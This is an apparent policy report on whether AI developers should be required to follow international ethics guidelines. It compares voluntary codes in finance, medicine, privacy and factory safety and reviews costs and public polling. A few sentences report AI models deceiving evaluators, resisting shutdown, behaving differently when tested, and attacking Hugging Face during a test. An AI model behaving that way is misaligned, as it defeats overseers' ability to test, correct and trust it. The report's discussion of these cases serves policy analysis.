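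Britain is trying to reach an agreement that includes both the United States and China. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

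Independent checks would be an important addition, because the G20's 2019 principles have none. But G20 agreements are political commitments, and Britain has not yet said who would do the checking or what would happen to a developer that refused. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter. If other governments also wait, a slow negotiation could delay the national laws that developers have to obey.

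### Would a treaty bind more firmly?

The best argument for a treaty is that it makes a commitment harder to abandon. A new government can ignore the OECD Recommendation without telling anyone. A party to the Council of Europe's treaty would have to keep an independent oversight body, report to the other parties, and give formal notice before leaving. The treaty also bars states from using reservations to exclude particular provisions, except under its clause for federal countries. Campaigners and opposition politicians could point to a legal obligation when criticising a government, and judges could take it into account when interpreting national law.

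That protection is limited because a state can leave the treaty about three to four months after giving notice, without having to give a reason, or stay and change its declaration on private companies. The treaty would make the most difference in countries that have signed but have no general AI law, such as the United Kingdom, and most clearly for people affected by public bodies' decisions. In the EU, the AI Act already requires more of developers than the treaty does.

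Critics argue that states accept binding texts only after weakening them. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* calls the treaty's intention laudable but says it suffers from the exemptions needed to satisfy many nations. Comparing the treaty with voluntary texts only partly supports the critics. UNESCO asked companies to assess their environmental impact and ruled out social scoring, and the treaty does neither. But the treaty is firmer than UNESCO's Recommendation on oversight, and much firmer than the G7 Code on remedy. Its clearest weakness is its treatment of private companies, the part that matters most for regulating developers.

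If important states such as the United States and China also stay out, a treaty can reach their developers only through the countries where those developers sell their products. The EU already regulates foreign developers this way through the AI Act, and a group of smaller markets could do the same. A treaty would help those markets by making their rules more alike, so that developers would find it harder to play one market off against another.

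Countries that had no part in the negotiations may also prefer to write their own rules. Okolo and Raji, in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe the African Union's strategy as a foundation for a binding regional agreement. They report concerns that rules copied from Europe may not suit countries with different social norms and less capacity for enforcement. An African treaty might deal better with data centres' water use, for example, but each additional regional treaty would give developers another set of duties to reconcile.

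States could later make the Council of Europe's treaty stricter by adding agreements on particular subjects or by amending it. But an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government that wanted to keep its freedom over private companies could block the change for all the others.

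## What happened when other fields made voluntary codes enforceable?

In other fields, voluntary codes have changed behaviour most when outsiders could check compliance and withhold something valuable, such as investment, publication or orders. Progress often took years, and many governments and companies learned to meet the formal requirements without solving the underlying problem.

| Field | Text | Who checks | Cost of failing |
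|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | The Financial Action Task Force's 40 Recommendations | Assessors from other countries | Public listing, which may deter banks and investors |
| Privacy | The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines | National data protection authorities, once a law exists | Orders and fines |
| Medical research | The Declaration of Helsinki (1964) | Ethics committees, journals and drug regulators | No permission to start, no publication, or no licence for the drug |
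| Factory conditions | Private standards such as SA8000 | Auditors whom the factory or its customers pay | Loss of a certificate or orders |
| Factory safety in Bangladesh | The Bangladesh Accord (2013) | Engineers employed by the Accord | Loss of orders for factories, arbitration for brands |

### Money laundering: peer review and public lists

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Under its Recommendations, countries should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The Recommendations are not a treaty, and FATF (2012) expects countries to adapt them to their circumstances. FATF has only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to the Recommendations, most of them through regional bodies.

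Assessors from other countries examine whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws work. Under the rules in FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country faces further review if, for instance, it falls well short on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations, or is rated low on at least six of 11 measures of effectiveness. It then has a year to improve. If it does too little, FATF agrees an action plan with the government and names the country on a public list. According to FIA (2025), Uganda's financial intelligence authority, assessors visit again once the country has completed the plan, and FATF's members decide by consensus whether to remove it from the list.

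FATF keeps a "grey list" of countries that are co-operating, which carries no formal sanctions, and a "black list", which contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026. It asks other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)). At its meeting that month, FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

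The grey list can still hurt a country because banks and investors use it to judge risk. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors may restrict a listed country's access to capital and so push its government to comply. Binding EU law adds to the pressure by requiring a separate European list of high-risk countries, which includes 88% of those on FATF's lists, according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*.

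Many governments have responded by passing laws. FATF (2022) reports that the share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76%. By October 2024, FATF had publicly named 112 countries and territories, of which 85 had made the necessary reforms and left the process (SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*). Mauritius, for example, was put on the grey list in 2020, set up a compulsory register of companies' real owners, and left it in 2021.

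### What a listing costs

Estimates of how much grey-listing reduces capital inflows differ widely. Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) found an average fall of 7.6% of GDP across 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026) put the fall at between 1.3% and 2.6%, and found that only 40–70% of it reversed after a country left the list.

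Both studies use quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter under the higher estimate and $325–650 million under the lower range.

Other researchers have found little or no effect. The effect of a listing is difficult to isolate because the weak controls that put a country on the list may also deter investors, and because investors can leave before FATF announces its decision. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to avoid this problem by looking for a sudden change at the date of publication. Banks may also learn little from a country's place on FATF's list, because they consult many other lists and buy detailed reports on individual clients. But a government that expects a listing to be expensive has a reason to pass laws even if it overestimates the expense.

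### Compliance on paper

The main criticism of FATF's system is that countries learn to pass laws without reducing crime. FATF's own figures support this. Of 120 countries assessed, 97% had only low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering in the private sector. About half had adequate laws on revealing who really owns a company, but only 9% were applying them effectively. FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach.

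Uganda passed several laws on money laundering and terrorism after being grey-listed by FATF, which removed it from the list in November 2017. FATF put it back in February 2020 after a new evaluation found further deficiencies, according to U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*.

FATF has tried to correct this. Its latest round of evaluations gives more weight to results, and some countries receive a list of required actions with deadlines (FATF, 2025). There is still little evidence on whether the system reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results cover money flows through formal channels and do not show any effect on crime.

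### Privacy: from guidelines to national law

The OECD adopted its privacy guidelines in September 1980. Their eight principles include limiting the collection of personal data, stating what the data are for, keeping them secure, and letting people see and correct their own records.

Privacy laws were already spreading before the OECD issued its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data*. Sweden had passed the first national act in 1973, and more than a third of the OECD's 24 members had legislation by 1980, according to the OECD's *The Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2011). The OECD acted partly because it feared conflicting national laws would obstruct the flow of data between countries. The guidelines gave members without privacy laws a common model.

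Some OECD members took a long time to pass and enforce privacy laws. The Dutch government proposed a law in 1981 but did not have an act and an authority to enforce it until 1988. Turkey, a founding member of the OECD, did not pass its general data protection law until 2016. When the OECD surveyed its members in 2019, all 28 that replied had privacy legislation and had set up, or were setting up, an enforcement authority (OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council* (2021)).

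The United States was one of the 28, although it has no general federal privacy law. It has laws for particular sectors, and 24 states have passed broader ones, according to *International & U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know*, a software vendor's guide. "Having a privacy law" can therefore mean very different levels of protection.

Privacy law has also spread well beyond the OECD. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* reports that an average of 3.3 more countries have adopted such laws each year since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Much of this spread is due to European law. The Council of Europe opened a binding data protection treaty for signature in 1981, and a 1995 EU directive restricted the transfer of Europeans' data to countries without adequate protection, which gave governments elsewhere a commercial reason to legislate.

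These figures count laws and do not measure how well companies protect people's data. The OECD also judged its guidelines less successful at their other purpose, protecting privacy without creating barriers to data flows.

Europe has moved faster on AI legislation than it did on privacy, with the EU passing its AI Act five years after the OECD adopted its AI Principles. But privacy law gave individuals a simple way to test compliance, since they can ask a company for their own file and complain if it refuses. A rejected job applicant can't test an AI system for discrimination that way, because the evidence is in how the system treats thousands of other people.

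### Medical research: three separate gatekeepers

The World Medical Association, which represents national associations of doctors, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The Declaration sets ethical rules for research on people, such as the requirement to obtain their informed consent. Governments did not negotiate it, and it has no legal force of its own.

A 1975 revision gave the Declaration two means of enforcement by saying that researchers should submit their plans to an independent committee and that journals should refuse to publish experiments that broke its principles. National laws also strengthened the committees' position. In the United States, a 1974 law required ethics review at institutions seeking federal research grants, after the public learned that government doctors had left hundreds of black men in Tuskegee untreated for syphilis. Drug regulators became a third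 check because they can reject evidence from an unethical trial when a company applies to sell a drug.

A regulator can also stop using the code it enforces. The US Food and Drug Administration used to accept certain foreign trials if they followed the Declaration of Helsinki. In 2008 it replaced that condition with Good Clinical Practice, a more technical standard that regulators and drug companies had developed together. A 2005 EU directive instead required trials to follow the 1996 version of the Declaration, so later revisions did not automatically apply.

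Nobody can say how many abusive experiments the Declaration has prevented, but there is good evidence that journals can change researchers' conduct. In 2004, leading medical editors announced that they would publish only clinical trials that researchers had publicly registered at the start. The policy makes it harder to hide a trial with disappointing results. Between May and October 2005, as the deadline passed, the number of trials on the main American register rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. The Declaration did not require registration until 2008.

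A legal duty with weak enforcement achieved less than the journal editors' policy. A 2007 American law requires the organisers of many trials to report their results within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline, and the regulator had not fined anyone for missing it. The editors' policy was not law, but researchers who ignored it lost the chance to publish in the editors' journals, which they badly wanted to do.

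Ethics committees can also approve transplant research without asking whether the organ donors consented. In 2019 Wendy Rogers and colleagues reviewed 445 published studies of organ transplants in China, where hospitals had used organs from executed prisoners. Of these, 73% reported ethics committee approval, but 99% did not report that the donors had consented.

### Factory conditions: Ali Enterprises and the Bangladesh Accord

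Clothing brands have long used private "social audits" to check conditions in their suppliers' factories. SA8000, one of the best-known standards, covers subjects including child labour, working hours and safety, and draws on International Labour Organization conventions. Certified factories find it easier to win orders from Western brands.

In August 2012 the Italian company RINA issued an SA8000 certificate to the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, which a Pakistani contractor had inspected for RINA. About three weeks later, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but this does not explain why so many people couldn't get out. RINA denied responsibility. Victims' groups complained to the Italian National Contact Point, where mediation ended without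 an agreement.

The following April, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the garment factories inside, but their standard did not require them to examine the building's structure. Within weeks, clothing brands and two international trade union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined the accord, which covered about 1,600 factories.

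The Accord differed from a social audit in several ways:

- The brands funded it, and its own engineers carried out the inspections, so factory owners could not choose who inspected them.
- It published each factory's hazards and its progress on repairs.
- Brands had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make repairs, but also had to make sure that their suppliers could afford them.
- Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and courts could enforce the result.

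Unions used the last power against two brands in 2016. Both cases ended in settlements, one of them worth $2.3 million.

By October 2014 the engineers had found more than 80,000 hazards in about 1,100 factories. Social auditors had presumably visited many of these factories before. Most factories missed their repair deadlines. When the original agreement ended in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed roughly 85% of the problems found in the first inspections. Outsiders could check the Accord's figure against the published reports on individual factories.

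Binding arbitration may not explain most of this progress. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no power to take companies to binding arbitration. It reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. Both programmes inspected buildings against engineering standards, published findings and excluded factories that refused to improve, and these practices may have been decisive. But the Alliance might have done less without a strong competitor.

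Even thorough inspections protect people only from the dangers they cover. The Accord was not inspecting boilers in 2017, when one exploded at a factory under the agreement and killed 13 people.

### Who could withhold something from an AI developer?

For AI, the closest equivalent to a drug regulator is the European Commission, which can restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. But a drug company needs permission before it sells a drug, whereas the Commission generally acts after a model is on sale.

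FATF's method would be hard to copy for AI. Lagarda and Verastegui found that listing reduced inflows mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which depend much less on other countries' approval. An AI blacklist could therefore pressure the governments that matter least to developing the most capable models.

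Business customers could enforce a code on AI developers, as clothing brands did on factories in Bangladesh, but they would have less leverage. About 200 brands could choose among thousands of factories, whereas millions of AI customers depend on a handful of leading developers, and a bank that rejects one has few alternatives. Suppliers of advanced chips and cloud computing have more leverage because there are so few of them, but they are often investors in the developers they would have to cut off.

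Scientific publication gives even less leverage over AI developers. Since 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has asked researchers to consider the ethical effects of their work, but a developer can publish on its own website instead and still sell its model.

### Who chooses the inspector?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually strong evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories to follow different rules. These factories' auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

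AI developers still mostly choose their own auditors, as RINA's clients did. Assigning auditors at random would work less well for AI than it did in Gujarat, because few people are qualified to examine the most capable models. The Gujarat auditors also measured a defined quantity against a legal limit, and AI auditors often have neither.

### What can be published, and what can be fixed?

FATF and the Accord both published outsiders' findings. AI has no comparable public record, because companies write the G7 reports themselves and can redact what outsiders find. Some secrecy is easier to defend in AI than in a factory, where announcing that a staircase is blocked helps the people who work there. But an AI auditor could publish the number of serious problems, when the developer learned of them and whether it had fixed them, without describing how to reproduce them.

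Fixing the problems may be harder than publishing them. Engineers know what a safe fire exit looks like and can confirm that a factory has installed one, but AI developers have no agreed fix for a model that behaves differently when tested. FATF's experience suggests that governments and companies will make the easiest changes first, such as passing laws and writing policies. AI companies have already done this to some extent by publishing safety frameworks that do not clearly define how much risk is too much.

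## Should developers be required to follow these guidelines?

Governments have good reason to make developers follow parts of the guidelines, but the case for making the full texts binding is weak. Most people in the debate take one of four positions: make the guidelines binding, keep them voluntary, write narrower rules on severe risks, or first let more countries help write the guidelines.

### Make the guidelines binding

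One argument for a legal requirement is that competition discourages voluntary testing. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models. One spends two months on outside tests and repairs, while the other releases at once and takes the customers. A legal duty to test would place the same burden on both. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a similar argument from Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Pascal wants legal liability and regulation to change the race between developers, because the American public bears the consequences of their unsafe decisions.

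Another argument concerns ethics washing, the use of ethical talk to look responsible and avoid regulation. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an analysis of 21 guidelines, argues that the industry's own codes suggest to legislators that companies can govern themselves. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), much of which appears to date from 2018, calls self-regulation laudable but argues that protecting human rights "cannot be left to self-regulation or soft law". The charge fits codes that companies wrote better than it fits the OECD's or UNESCO's guidelines, although a company can also cite UNESCO's to look responsible.

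Munn (2022) argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that the principles are meaningless, because people dispute what they require; isolated, because the industry and its professional training largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because nothing happens to a company that breaks them.

Defenders answer that guidelines are still new and can improve. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) argues that principles were already shaping regulation in the EU and the United States, as well as companies' impact assessments. The EU's later use of the OECD's definition of AI supports this. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) objects to treating law and ethics as rivals, since morality calls for effective laws and outside checks. *AI Ethics Needs Good Data* (2021) describes a related worry that attacks on corporate ethics programmes, or "ethics bashing", distract from ethics in its wider sense.

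Munn's critique also exposes a problem with making guidelines compulsory, because a law can attach penalties to a principle without making its meaning any clearer. If nobody can say what "fair" requires of a hiring tool, fining its developer for unfairness would be arbitrary. Legislators would therefore have to define a principle before enforcing it.

### Keep them voluntary

President Trump is the most prominent defender of self-regulation, saying that AI companies "understand that they have to self-police". On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of six companies signed the accord that commits the companies to hire outside auditors. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its official name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber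 and colleagues that the accord is meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

Supporters of voluntary guidelines argue that technology changes faster than law. The EU's AI Act supports their argument, because the Commission proposed it in April 2021 and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But a law can state a duty and let a regulator update the details. Waiting is also risky, because conclusive evidence may arrive too late to prevent harm, as Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* They recommend making society more resilient, for instance by limiting how far a harm can spread, instead of relying on predictions of how likely it is.

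Flexible texts also attract governments that would refuse a treaty. The United States, for example, has accepted the OECD and G7 texts but has not ratified the Council of Europe's convention. However, a country can make guidelines compulsory for companies that sell there without asking other countries to do the same. Brazil could turn parts of UNESCO's Recommendation into law while the text stayed voluntary elsewhere. But if governments come to expect guidelines to become law, they may insist on weaker wording in the next text, which would strengthen the argument for keeping guidelines voluntary.

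Robin Jia, a computer scientist, is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Even the accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, so their disagreement with people who want compulsory rules is partly about when to legislate.

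### Write narrower rules for severe risks

The OECD and UNESCO wrote their guidelines for AI in general, from film recommenders to medical software. Requiring developers to follow them would not establish which dangerous capabilities to test for, or what result should stop a release. A narrower law could require an outside team to test how much every leading model helps with biological weapons, and ban the release of any model that exceeds a set limit.

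The AI Policy Institute, an American group that conducts polls on AI, summarises the case for specific rules in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Supporters of regulation argue that, in controlled tests, leading models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown, and that capabilities useful for discovering drugs also make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. Failures that people can manage today could be intolerable in systems that run critical infrastructure.

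According to the same summary, sceptics reply that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and giving more people access to legal and medical expertise. They argue that premature rules would sacrifice those gains and help China. Their argument is a reason to keep the rules few and precise, but it does not show that testing a handful of leading models would slow drug discovery.

A better objection is that rules on catastrophes don't help someone wrongly refused a loan by software. Tests before release can also come too late to prevent harm, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Narrow rules therefore deal well with particular dangers, but they are a poor substitute for the full guidelines.

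### Widen the authorship first

Okolo and Raji argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the OECD Principles and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence without most of the countries they call the Global Majority, and that this exclusion could widen existing inequalities. They want those countries to take a meaningful part in writing the rules.

Bills in Nigeria and Kenya suggest what laws there might contain. One Nigerian bill passed its second reading in December 2024, along with three others. It includes human rights, transparency, fairness and privacy, and provides for penalties. Okolo and Raji note that it leaves out sustainability and inclusive growth, which are both in the OECD Principles. A Kenyan bill from 2023 would require licences for AI and robotics. Its principles include the public good, safety and accountability, but critics call its approach narrow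 and its enforcement weak.

Two bills cannot represent the Global Majority, but they suggest that the dispute is more about who turns values into rules than about which values matter. Licensing, for instance, departs further from the OECD's approach than any principle on the Kenyan list.

The main argument against waiting is that people need protection now, and most leading developers are in the United States and China. California can require an American company to test its models without imposing anything on Nigeria, and Nigerian users may benefit. But the product they get may reflect California's priorities. For example, the developer may have tested it for bias in English but not in Hausa. The authorship argument is therefore a weak reason to delay domestic rules for domestic developers, though it is a strong reason not to press other countries to copy those rules.

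### Can regulators enforce vague duties fairly?

Courts have long enforced vague duties such as "reasonable care" by building up precedents, but AI regulators have very few. Even on specific yes-or-no questions, the two researchers who scored companies on the White House commitments disagreed nearly a quarter of the time. Two inspectors judging whether a company "respects human dignity" would probably disagree more often, so whether a company was fined could depend on which inspector it got.

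Making guidelines more precise also makes them harder to apply across different contexts. *Ethics as a service* (2021) concluded that almost all the existing tools for putting principles into practice were either too flexible, which leaves room for ethics washing, or too strict to suit different contexts. For example, a rule that every AI decision needs human approval would make sense for prison sentences but not for spam filters.

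### Would mandates slow useful work?

No published study appears to have measured the cost to developers of complying with the OECD, UNESCO or G7 texts. The closest figures are forecasts for the EU's AI Act. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the Act would add €6,000–7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for checking that the system complies. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system, which the Act also requires, would cost €193,000–330,000.

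The last figure shows how compliance costs can favour large firms. A company with one product would pay the whole amount for it, while a company with 50 would pay €3,900–6,600 per product. A small firm that already has such a system would pay much less. These forecasts came from the institution proposing the law, before anyone had tried to comply with it.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, drove about a third of apps from Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that the market for websites' technology suppliers became 17% more concentrated soon after the law took effect. Both results support the worry about small firms. But some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data that people did not want to share, and a law on personal data is only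 a rough guide to the effects of an AI law.

The case for a mandate depends heavily on which developers it covers. A leading developer can easily afford a basic outside audit, but the cost could ruin a start-up. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers from the most expensive duties, though that would leave some risks uncovered, because a small company can still build a discriminatory hiring tool.

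### Would developers relocate?

One reason for countries to align their requirements, according to Faveri and colleagues, is "regulatory venue shopping", in which international firms seek out the most convenient rules. There is little evidence of how often this happens in AI, and no study appears to have counted developers that moved because of an ethics or safety law.

Moving abroad would not exempt a developer from a law such as the AI Act, which also covers foreign companies that sell in Europe. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming law, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

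Companies are more likely to withhold a product than to move. In 2024 Meta kept some of its models that handle images as well as text out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. That deprived European businesses of the models without making Meta's users elsewhere any safer. A large market can accept this risk more easily than a small one, because a developer loses more revenue by staying out of it.

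### What people say they want

Many surveys have asked about regulating AI, but none of the main ones appears to have asked whether developers should have to follow the OECD, UNESCO or G7 texts. The closest question came from BCS, the British professional body for IT. In its survey before the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, 82% of IT professionals thought that any organisation using AI or similarly high-stakes technology should have to publish an ethics policy on it, but a company could meet that requirement without following its policy.

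Surveys of the general public have focused on safety. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a direct question about compulsory standards, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covered disclosure of test results. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

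| Survey | Sample | What people chose or judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, June 2026 | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
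| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, July 2026 | Requiring companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 89% support |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 adults in seven countries, December 2025 | Rules developed by "government authorities" or "technology firms" | Government rules ahead by about three percentage points |

Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented proposals that differed in their purpose, who wrote them and whether they were national or international. People chose proposals to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" 12 percentage points more often than proposals to strengthen "technological innovation in AI". Their preference for government rules was much weaker and varied by country. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government rules, but Indians and South Africans had no clear preference and Brazilians slightly preferred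 rules from technology firms. American polls are therefore a poor guide to what people want elsewhere.

Support also depends on how the question is worded. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. In the version with the highest support, the alternative to mandatory standards to prevent bioweapons and loss of human control was to make users responsible for any illegal activity, which few people would choose. Gallup found that 54% of Americans wanted the government to make the rules and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set. The figures total more than 100%, so evidently many people saw the two as compatible.

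Public support for compulsory rules seems to survive some counterarguments. In 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals. However, people may have conflicting goals. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and that the poll did not establish which goal they would put first.

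### The whole UNESCO text or five duties

A country could make UNESCO's Recommendation binding on developers by passing a one-line law that requires them to follow the whole text, or by turning a few of its demands into duties that an examiner can check. The table gives five such duties for software that helps to make decisions about people. The demands come from UNESCO, but the duties and checks are invented.

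| UNESCO's demand | Duty on the developer | How an examiner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Test systems that may threaten human rights | Before release, publish error rates by sex and age for hiring, credit and housing software | Repeat a sample of the tests |
| Tell people when AI informs a decision about them | Build in a notice that customers cannot switch off | Submit a test application |
| Give reasons for the decision | Record the main factors behind each result | Ask for the records of 100 decisions |
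| Let a member of staff review and correct it | Allow the customer's staff to overrule any result | Try to overrule one |
| Assess environmental impact | Publish each model's yearly electricity use | Compare the figure with bills and meter readings |

The five duties are fairer than the one-line law to a company that wants to comply. A ten-person firm that makes credit-scoring software could work out what to do from the list. Under the one-line law, it would also have to promote "peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and no lawyer could say what would be enough. A regulator could use such a clause against almost any company it disliked. Many of UNESCO's other clauses are addressed to governments, so lawmakers would first have to specify which ones applied to developers.

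The full UNESCO text, however, covers much more than the five duties. A company that sells software to judge job applicants' honesty from their faces could publish its error rates, display the notice, record the factors, let staff overrule the results and report its electricity use, and still sell a product with no scientific basis. Under UNESCO's proportionality principle, a regulator could demand evidence of that basis. The five duties also omit UNESCO's ban on social scoring, and replace its call to reduce environmental harm with a duty to report electricity use.

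Developers could also avoid the narrow duties by describing their products differently, much as New York employers could decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law covered them. And a precise duty can be technically hard to meet. If the software uses a large language model, the developer may be unable to reliably identify the factors behind a result. The law would then keep that product off the market until explanations improved. That might be right for credit decisions, but lawmakers should choose it deliberately.

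A country could combine the two approaches by fining developers for breaking any of the five duties and using the rest of UNESCO's text only as grounds for ordering changes. The regulator could order the seller of the honesty software to produce scientific evidence or withdraw the product, and fine the seller only if it disobeyed. Companies would learn what a vague clause meant before they could be fined for breaking it, and published orders would gradually provide the precedents that AI regulation lacks. The main drawback is that an order would come too late to protect the first people harmed.
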